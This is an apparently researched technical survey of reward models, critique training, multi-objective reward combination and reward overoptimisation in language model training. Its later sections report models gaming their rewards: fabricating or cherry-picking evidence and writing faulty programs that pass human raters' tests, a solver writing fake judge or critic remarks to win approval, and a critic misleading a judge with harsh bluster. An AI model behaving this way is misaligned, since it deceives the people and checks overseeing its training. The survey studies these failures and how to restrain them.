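Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. The rubric writer learned first from those 12,000, then from all 60,000. On pairs without critiques, it received a higher reward when attempts with correct verdicts scored higher on its claims. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two starting models.

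| Training | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| EnGRICH without the quality score in the reward | 66.9% | 68.2% |
| EnGRICH without guided revision | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| EnGRICH with the rubric writer frozen after its first stage | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| EnGRICH with claims used only on pairs that have human critiques | 67.2% | 67.4% |

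EnGRICH gained about three points, while Wang and colleagues' method made almost no difference with these models and data. Freezing the rubric writer removed nearly all of the gain for Qwen and more than all of it for Gemma. Learning from the human critiques was therefore not enough, and the rubric writer also had to adapt during the main training, in which four-fifths of the pairs had only preference labels.

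To isolate the effect of human critiques, Li and colleagues repeated the training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 critiques, keeping the 60,000 pairs and their labels fixed. Accuracy and agreement with human critiques both rose with the number of critiques, and 3,000 were enough to help. The three-point gain in the table overstates the critiques' contribution, because the run without them still used a rubric writer, a verifier and guided revision.

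The improvement from 0 to 3,000 human critiques could come partly from Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger model that converts each critique into claims and labels the verifier's training examples. Without human critiques, the rubric writer and verifier receive no initial training on these claims and labels. A useful control would have Qwen3.7-Max write claims for the same pairs without seeing the human critiques.

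### Remove, shuffle and falsify

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a scorer uses a critique properly. The scorer may ignore the critique and rely on the answer alone. It may respond to the critique's tone instead of its content, and so score an answer described as "a thoughtful reply, though the dose is ten times too high" above one described as "clumsy, but the dose is right". Or it may follow any fluent objection, including a false one. Developers can distinguish these faults by changing the critiques in a gold-labelled test set while keeping the answers the same.

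They first need a baseline, which is the accuracy of a scorer trained without critiques. They then run three tests on the scorer that reads critiques:

- **Remove** the critiques.
- **Shuffle** them among answers whose critiques are equally harsh, which keeps the tone but breaks the link between critique and answer.
- **Falsify** their claims without changing the tone, for example by replacing a real bug with an imaginary one.

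| Scorer's behaviour | Remove | Shuffle | Falsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks critiques against the answer | Falls to about the baseline | Falls to about the baseline | Falls no lower than the baseline |
| Ignores critiques | No change | No change | No change |
| Follows tone | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Follows any relevant critique | Falls | Falls to about the baseline | Falls well below the baseline |

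Real scorers will show a mix of these patterns. Removing the critique is the least reliable test, since a scorer trained with critiques may do badly without one just because the input is unfamiliar. Replacing it with a neutral sentence such as "No critique is available" helps only if the scorer has seen that sentence in training.

Another quick check is to swap the critiques of the two answers in each pair. If accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, the scorer is using only the critiques, and if accuracy stays at 90%, the scorer is using only the answers.

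The critique that a generative reward model writes may not affect its verdict. To test whether it does, developers have to replace the critique after the model has written it and before it gives the verdict. Wang and colleagues found correct verdicts with flawed critiques, which would be unsurprising if the models had effectively settled on an answer before writing the critique.

The earlier experiments compared results with and without critiques, which can't separate the effect of the critiques' content from that of their tone. Wang and colleagues' trained model used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while a model rewarded only for correct verdicts used "comprehensive" and "clear" more. The new vocabulary may reflect better diagnosis or just a harsher manner, and shuffling the critiques would help show which. False critiques may also do harm. Critiques from the weakest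 critic made Ye and colleagues' smallest model less accurate on the trick questions than it was with no critiques.

### Predicting people or surpassing them

Most of this evidence is about predicting human judgement better, and the training rewards encourage little else. Both Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues give a reward of 0 to a verdict that contradicts the human label, even if the label is wrong. The measure of agreement with human critiques can also penalise a model for noticing more than the rater did. If a human critique gives one main reason, and the model gives that reason plus three other true ones, the model's precision is 1/4 and its recall is 1. This gives an F1 score of 0.4, so the critique counts as flawed.

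EnGRICH's quality score doesn't penalise extra remarks, and its rubric writer can list claims that appear in no human critique. But EnGRICH learns which claims matter from human critiques and preferences, so a claim that leads the model to overrule a mistaken label gets no credit. Most of the seven benchmarks also measure agreement with people, for example about which of two stories is better.

A few results use objective tests. Wang and colleagues had reward models choose the best of eight programs written by a language model. A single program passed its tests 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.0% for programs chosen by a reward model trained only on correct verdicts and 86.0% for programs chosen by the one trained on human critiques. Li and colleagues used their reward models to train a language model, then checked automatically whether it followed instructions such as a word limit. Its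 score rose from 84.8% to 87.1% with EnGRICH but fell to 83.7% with the reward model trained only on correct verdicts.

A program or a rule decided whether each output was correct, so these improvements reflect more than closer imitation of human preferences. But they don't show that the reward models surpassed their raters, because neither experiment measured how well those raters would have judged the same outputs.

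## Training on several objectives at once

The two-headed reward model minimises two losses at once, one for its critiques and one for its preferences. Developers often train on more objectives than that, such as a correct answer, a required format, a reasonable length and a style people like. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. Training moves the model in the direction that raises the reward fastest, called the gradient, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients:

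g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂.

Suppose training can change how much a model checks its work and how well it avoids repetition. The correctness reward rises with both, and say its gradient is (2, 1). A reward for short answers rises when the model checks less and repeats itself less, and say its gradient is (−2, 1). With equal weights the sum is (0, 2), so the model learns to avoid repetition but not to check its work more. If the length reward is ten times as large, perhaps because someone chose different units, the sum is (−18, 11). A small step in that direction makes the model less accurate, because the correctness reward changes in proportion to 2 × (−18) + 1 × 11 = −25.

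### How one reward takes over

In reinforcement learning, a reward's influence depends on how much it varies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the model write several answers to the same question. It gives each answer an advantage,

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with positive advantages more likely. A reward that is the same for every answer in the group has no effect, however large it is.

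Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on the advantage.

Ichihara and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model returned a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese translation, and it scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time. When the researchers divided each reward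 by its own standard deviation before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately, then rescale the sum over the whole training batch. They argue that GRPO discards information. If one of two answers earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or two. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two. In tests of calling software tools, a small Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs.

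Normalising each objective's rewards separately doesn't resolve a real conflict between objectives. Liu and colleagues describe three answers that each earn one reward, the first two for one objective and the third for the other. The normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first objective and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second. With equal weights, every answer's total is zero, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO preserves the difference between the answers. Only unequal weights or a priority rule can separate the first two answers from the third.

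It does prevent a side effect of such conflicts, which *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes. Opposed rewards can almost cancel, leaving answers with nearly equal totals, such as 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these totals, which is tiny, so the last answer gets an advantage of −1.73 even though its total is only 0.01 lower than the others.

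However, separate normalisation can magnify a reward that hardly varies. If 15 of 16 answers have the right format, the sixteenth gets a format score of −3.9. If it is also the only correct answer, its correctness score is +3.9, so the two scores cancel and it gets no credit for being right.

The evidence for separate normalisation is mixed. In *Two is better than one* (2026), accuracy stayed at its peak with separate normalisation but drifted down without it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) added a reward based on an agent's own predictions, and training collapsed under two methods that divide by the group's standard deviation but not under three that don't. In that paper, subtracting the average without dividing worked better than normalising separately. But when Liu and colleagues tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, their model never learned the required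 format. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training on one or a few processors, lists separate normalisation among the ideas that failed.

### Four ways to combine objectives

| Method | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | Developers would accept a loss on one objective for a gain on another, at a known rate | The easiest or most variable reward dominates |
| Changing schedule | A signal helps only early or late in training | The change comes at the wrong time |
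| Constraint | One objective has an acceptable level, and exceeding it matters little | An average hides failures on some kinds of request |
| Strict order | One signal is much more trustworthy than the others | The trusted signal's mistakes become final |

### Constraints

In a constraint, the developer maximises one reward R while keeping the average of a cost C, such as harmfulness, at or below a limit d. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form for safety training, which rewards each answer with R − λC. The multiplier λ is a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

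new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost − d)).

Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers and the step size η is 10. If 12% of a batch is harmful, λ rises by 0.7. If 3% is harmful, λ falls by 0.2, because there is room to make the model more helpful. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that λ rose during training until harmfulness fell below the limit, and then declined.

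*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) used R − λC to pick the best of several answers and varied the weight λ. When λ was too low, the chosen answers broke the harm limit, and when it was too high, they were less helpful than they needed to be.

GRPO complicates this because dividing by the standard deviation changes the gradient of the constrained objective. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore omits this division. It also gives each spending budget its own multiplier, so that underspending on one budget can't offset overspending on another. Separate multipliers for each type of question would also help with safety, since a model could meet a 5% limit on harmful answers overall while giving harmful answers to 40% of medical questions. If a learned model supplies the cost, the limit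 applies only to that model's estimate of harm.

### Reward schedules

The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training is a schedule, because its weight rises from zero. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, tested schedules for rewards on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems. The "hard" reward paid for an exactly correct answer, plus a small bonus for format. The "continuous" reward also gave credit for near misses, for text the model found predictable, for signs of step-by-step reasoning, and for agreement between the reasoning and the answer. One hybrid moved from the continuous reward to the hard one, and the other moved in the opposite direction. In the first, the hard reward's weight at step t was

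(t − 50) / 100

between steps 50 and 150, with 0 before and 1 after.

The hard reward gave 40% accuracy, the continuous reward 28%, and both hybrids 33%. Under the continuous reward, the model quickly learned to write predictable text but struggled to get more answers right. The continuous reward was the steadiest in the results and one hybrid was the least steady, although Sahoo says in the abstract that the hybrids converged faster and more stably than both pure rewards. With one run per reward and 100 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the hybrids may not actually be worse than the hard reward, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer either of them.

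There is little other evidence for schedules. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) relies on overall quality scores early in training and on specific checks later, but it didn't compare this with constant weights. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* found that phasing out its harmful reward worked only if done early enough. Weights can also be adjusted based on results instead of the step count. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) puts less weight on short answers whenever accuracy drops.

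### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Giving one objective more weight than another doesn't always make a model prioritize it. Liu and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Writing shorter answers is easier than solving harder problems, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly every length point within 100 steps, while its correctness fell. With a larger model, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit.

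If the points for correctness and length are simply added, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the length point only when the answer was correct. A short correct answer earns two points, a long correct one earns one, and a wrong answer earns none, whatever its length. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 competition.

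| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always paid | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always paid | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method improved on the untrained model's accuracy. The competition has only 30 problems, so the 2.3-point difference is weak evidence of a gain, but the method shortened most answers without a measurable loss of accuracy.

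Applying the length reward only to correct answers also avoids a failure that *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* analyses. When every answer in a group is wrong, the length penalty is the only part of the reward that varies. GRPO treats penalties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 the same as 1, 2, 3 and 4, so even a tiny penalty pushes the model hard towards very short answers.

### HERO: the verifier first, then the learned score

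*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) combines a verifier with a reward model and gives the verifier strict priority. A verifier that compares final answers gives no guidance when it accepts every answer in a group or rejects them all. A reward model can still rank those answers, but it sometimes scores a wrong answer above a right one. The paper's method, HERO, therefore uses the reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict.

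For each question, HERO separates the accepted answers from the rejected ones. Within each set it converts the reward model's scores to a scale from 0 to 1:

s = (score − lowest score in the set) / (highest score − lowest score).

A rejected answer then gets a reward of −α + 2αs, and an accepted answer gets 1 − β + 2βs. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for problems that are easy to verify and 0.1 for the others. As long as α + β < 1, the worst accepted answer gets a higher reward than the best rejected one.

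The table applies this to four answers, with α = β = 0.05, and compares it with an equal mix of the verdict and the raw score. GRPO converts the rewards to advantages in both cases.

| Answer | Verdict | Learned score | Equal mix | Advantage | HERO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but clumsy | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.61 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Correct and clear | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | +0.79 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
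| Wrong but persuasive | 0 | 8 | 4.0 | +1.14 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and confused | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

The equal mix makes the persuasive wrong answer more likely and the clumsy correct one less likely. A weight of 0.9 on the verdict would rank these four answers correctly. But by the inequality for mixing two scores, a wrong answer would still rank above a correct one if its learned score were more than nine points higher. HERO ranks correct answers above wrong ones whatever their learned scores are.

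Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems that are easy to verify. The table shows its average accuracy on four easy-to-verify test sets and on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule.

| Reward | Easy to verify | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Simple mix, 10% verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
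| Simple mix, 50% verifier | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Simple mix, 90% verifier | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Simple mixing added almost nothing to the verifier. HERO's advantage on HardVerify-Math is large, and much of it seems to come from ranking rejected answers. Tao and colleagues found that graded rewards for rejected answers helped more than graded rewards for accepted ones.

The result was much closer when they trained on hard-to-verify problems. In this setting, they also compared HERO with two language models used as verifiers and added a second test set of about 750 textbook questions.

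| Reward | HardVerify-Math | Textbook questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 59.2% | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| Rule-based verifier only | 58.4% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| General Reasoner, a model-based verifier | 59.6% | 48.4% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as verifier | 57.2% | 51.7% | 54.5% |
| HERO | 59.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

HERO's lead comes entirely from the textbook questions. The standard errors are about three points on the first test and two on the second, so an average lead of two points could be chance. Surprisingly, HERO did better on these tests after training on easy-to-verify problems, with an average of 66.3%. The selection of training problems may explain this. Tao and colleagues had a model attempt each problem and labeled the problem hard to verify if the verifier rejected the attempt. A rejected attempt may have been wrong, so some of these problems were probably difficult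 rather than hard to verify.

### What HERO's limits do not control

HERO's bounds give little protection when the verifier gives every answer to a question the same verdict. Suppose it rejects all four answers in the example. HERO's rewards then lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, which gives the persuasive wrong answer an advantage of +1.31. Changing α doesn't affect this figure. On such questions, HERO is the same as training on the reward model alone, which made accuracy collapse in some of Tao and colleagues' runs. The verifier's verdicts on other questions may prevent a collapse, but developers should track how many groups of answers have a single verdict.

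HERO's second component gives more weight to questions where the reward model's scores vary widely. Its formula multiplies all of a question's rewards by one number, which the same division by the group's standard deviation cancels exactly. Yet Tao and colleagues report that this weighting raised accuracy on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%. They may have applied it after the division, since they describe it as reweighting advantages; otherwise, the improvement was chance.

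A strict order also prevents HERO from fully correcting the verifier's errors. On 750 answers to hard-to-verify problems, the rule-based verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones. HERO can rank a wrongly rejected answer above other rejected ones, but never above an accepted one. The method therefore suits a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. It would be dangerous if the model being trained could learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

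*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) supports putting correctness first. It trained a model on a learned score for problem-solving strategies, counting the score only when the answer was correct. Without that restriction, accuracy peaked in the second pass through the data and fell in the third. Unlike HERO, it didn't use the learned score to rank wrong answers, and no experiment compares the two choices directly.

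### Critics rewarded for successful revisions

Some objectives are hard to combine because nobody can measure them well separately. A good critique should be accurate, specific and useful, and a developer could score each quality and weight the scores. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a single reward instead. The critic comments on a program, a second model revises it, and the critic earns 1 if the revision passes all its tests and 0 if not. The critic first trains on critiques that a model wrote with access to test results, then with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

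Xie and colleagues evaluated a trained critic on a set of programming contest problems, without giving it access to the tests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 7.9% of the problems alone and 8.4% after critiquing its own work. With the trained critic, it solved 11.8% after one revision and 16.2% after five. When the critic was trained only on written critiques, without reinforcement learning, the model solved 8.4%, because the critic often led it to break correct programs. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of all programs broken this way from 3.0% to 0.9%.

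The critic also helped a stronger model, GPT-4o, improve from 20.6% to 25.5% after five revisions. On a second benchmark, LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with an untrained Qwen critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%). Revised programs there were also more likely to time out. When Qwen wrote the programs, 16.6% timed out with the trained critic's help, compared with 10.5% without it.

This reward is a good measure of whether a critique helps a model fix a program, but it doesn't reliably show whether the critique is true. A critic can earn the reward by rewriting the program inside the critique, or by making a false complaint that happens to prompt a successful revision. Developers who want critiques for human judges would need a separate reward for accurate claims.

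### Published mixtures from 2026

Most recipes published in 2026 combine two or three kinds of signal:

- **Human-style preference and a checklist.** *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained image generators on a preference score and a yes-or-no checklist of what the image should contain. Training on either reward alone lowered the other. Normalising them separately before adding them raised both.
- **Preference labels and rubrics.** *C2* (2026) trained a judge on a plain sum of three rewards, each +1 or −1, for following the format, agreeing with the preference label, and recognising whether a rubric was helpful or misleading. A judge that gets only the rubric wrong earns 1, the same as a judge that gets only the preference wrong.
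- **Rubrics, overall quality and code.** *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses code only for surface rules such as length and keywords. It has no special treatment for cases where its signals strongly disagree.
- **Rules and principles.** *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has a model check each rubric item and gives hard rules and general principles different weights.

Larger developers also train on more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi in connection with rewards for style, consistency and length. These recipes show which signals developers combine but give little evidence about how best to weight them, so a developer has to find the weights by experiment.

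### Setting the weights

1. **Train on each reward alone.** These runs show whether a mixture adds anything to its best component, and whether improving one objective damages another.
2. **Log every objective separately.** Record its average, its standard deviation within groups and its correlation with the final advantage. A total can rise while correctness falls, and Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.
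3. **Count the groups with a single verdict.** If the verifier rejects every answer to most questions, the secondary rewards are doing most of the training, whatever their weights.
4. **Fix the scales, then vary one weight at a time.** Try zero, a quarter of the current value, the current value and four times that value, with everything else unchanged. If a fourfold change makes no difference, the reward may be too easy or the normalisation may be cancelling the weight. Try a constraint or a strict order instead.
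5. **Check gold performance at each setting and at several points in training.** In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training reward kept rising after the score from a reference panel had levelled off. Include correct answers that the verifier rejects and persuasive wrong ones.
6. **Repeat the best two or three settings with new random seeds.** Choose between them on one gold-labelled sample and report the result on another.

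## How a learner exploits mixed supervision, and what restrains it

Signals that work well on a gold-labelled sample can stop working during training, because training changes the outputs they score. The learner tries many outputs and repeats whatever scores well. If a judge wrongly favours one output in a thousand, the learner may find that output and produce it constantly.

### How a rare mistake takes over

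Suppose a model answers questions and an AI judge approves or rejects each answer. At first, 60% of the answers are right, 39.9% are plainly wrong, and 0.1% are wrong but cite an invented theorem. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones, and every answer with an invented theorem. In each round, the developer keeps the approved answers and trains the model to reproduce them in the same proportions. After t rounds, the three kinds of answer are in the ratio

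0.6 × 0.9^t : 0.399 × 0.1^t : 0.001.

| Rounds | Right answers | Answers the judge approves | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 89% | 90% |
| 20 | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| 60 | 52% | 95% | 47% |
| 100 | 2% | 99.8% | 1% |

The first two rounds remove nearly all the plainly wrong answers. But answers with invented theorems always pass, while right answers pass only 90% of the time, so the ratio of invented-theorem answers to right ones grows by about 11% every round. The approval rate keeps rising, and a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Testing the judge beforehand wouldn't have helped much, because approving invented theorems lowered its initial accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

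Now suppose the developer keeps only answers that a second judge also approves. The second judge has the same approval rates as the first, and their errors on right and plainly wrong answers are independent. Right answers pass both judges 81% of the time, plainly wrong ones 1%, and invented theorems still 100%. The inventions become as common as right answers after about 30 rounds instead of 60, because the second judge rejects some right answers and none of the inventions. Measuring the judges' error consistency on the model's original outputs would not reveal the problem, because it is only about 0.01.

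A second signal that looked up theorems and rejected just 30% of the invented ones would prevent this. Inventions would pass 70% of the time and right answers 81%, so the inventions would become rarer with every round. The learner might still find another trick that passes both signals, but it would have fewer to choose from.

### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scores, in place of human ratings. They trained smaller reward models on labels it generated, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

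"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. When the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best, the gold score is d(α − βd). Under reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β log d). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain falls back to zero at twice the value of d where the score peaks under the first formula, and at about 2.7 times that value under the second.

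Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Penalising distance from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, expected quality still rises with the reward. When their variances are equal, each extra point of reward reflects, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of noise. A decline requires a different kind of error, such as one that becomes common among the highest-scoring outputs, as the invented theorems did.

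DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Developers also can't yet calculate how many preference labels would make a given amount of training safe. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

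### Misleading human raters

The gold scores in those experiments came from a model, so the experiments couldn't show whether a learner exploits people's own mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were hardly more accurate.

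On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that human raters approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models fabricated evidence or cherry-picked it from the passages, and wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

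In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue that the reading experiment made honest learning almost impossible. The reward model never saw the passage, and the learner saw fewer than 500 tokens of it, too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When they gave both models the full passage and used a newer learner, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they used the newer learner but kept the original restrictions, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

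The critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. One version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They answer that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, and that many developers can't afford to train on long texts.

The reply is a reasonable description of weak oversight, but it narrows the original claim. When neither the learner nor the reward model can see the passage, the learner can do little to earn reward except argue convincingly. The increases of about 24 points are therefore a poor estimate of RLHF's effect when both models have the information they need.

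### Debate during training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can keep a judge reliable while the learner tries to fool it. In earlier sections, critics helped to label fixed sets of answers. Here, the critic and the solver both learn during training:

1. A model of roughly the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solves a competition mathematics problem.
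2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique of the solution.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times and never receives any training.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

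In the baseline, the judge sees the solution without a critique. A third version rewards the solver for matching the known answer. The other two use known answers only to measure the results.

In the baseline, the reward rose while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem asked in how many orders a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 had already been typed. The solver counted 128 orders by assuming letter 9 would come next. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 could arrive at any later point or might already have been typed. The judge approved the solution, which included remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws" (Bob was the critic's name in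 the debate).

With a real critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge approved and rejected, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. The coefficient shows a judge becoming too lenient more clearly than accuracy does. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. If the judge goes from approving 70 right and 10 wrong answers to approving all 75 right and 20 wrong, its accuracy falls only from 85% to 80%, but the coefficient falls from 0.58 to 0.40.

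The solver's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.63% in the baseline, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with training on known answers. The performance gap recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

This formula measures the gap from the baseline model's accuracy, while the weak-to-strong experiments measure it from the supervisor's accuracy. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. From that starting point, the baseline recovered 56% of the gap and debate recovered 76%, so even the baseline's best model was more accurate than its judge.

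The 45% figure is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single training run. A ceiling one point higher would make it 37%, and one point lower would make it 57%. Debate's stability matters more than its two-point lead, because a developer without gold labels can't tell when the baseline has reached its peak.

The comparison is confounded because debate trained the solver more slowly, with a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch. Slower training could by itself delay reward hacking. A baseline with the same learning rate would show how much of the benefit came from the critic.

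### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, according to a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised longer ones, but they did not limit the critic's private reasoning.

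A limit of 150 words can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error, and it doesn't make the critic honest. The prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded only rejections, and late in training the critic rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems, and sometimes resorted to bold type and capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this behavior because they keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. But a judge that responds to bluster may miss a real flaw that the critic describes calmly.

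The critic could also tell right answers from wrong ones better than it could persuade the judge. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when Kenton and colleagues trained it on known answers, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict. A judge whose verdicts rarely change, or change erratically, may therefore limit what debate can achieve.

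A rebuttal from the solver helped when the judge was weaker, but not with the normal judge. The weaker judge had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict. It lost accuracy fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the solver could also reply. With this judge and a rebuttal, the solver was almost as accurate as with the normal judge and a single critique.

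Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### When the critic wins and the learner still improves

In Wells, Velja and colleagues' *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (2026), the critic learned to fool the judge. It used increasingly harsh language to call correct solutions incomplete or inadequate. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

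| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model |
| Problems | Competition mathematics the learner often failed | Harder problems from MATH, an older test |
| Limit on a critique | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or nearly 600 words |
| Debate runs | Four, pooled | One random seed |
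| Judge during debate training | Stable for much longer | Rejected more correct answers |
| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |

The looser length limit probably contributed to the difference, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same kind of exploitation before they imposed their own limit. They suggest another cause was that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to weaken it artificially by restricting its reasoning. The judge's strength also matters, since the Qwen judge resisted the harsh critiques for longer than the Llama judge. The critic had the last word in both main experiments, so that can't explain the difference.

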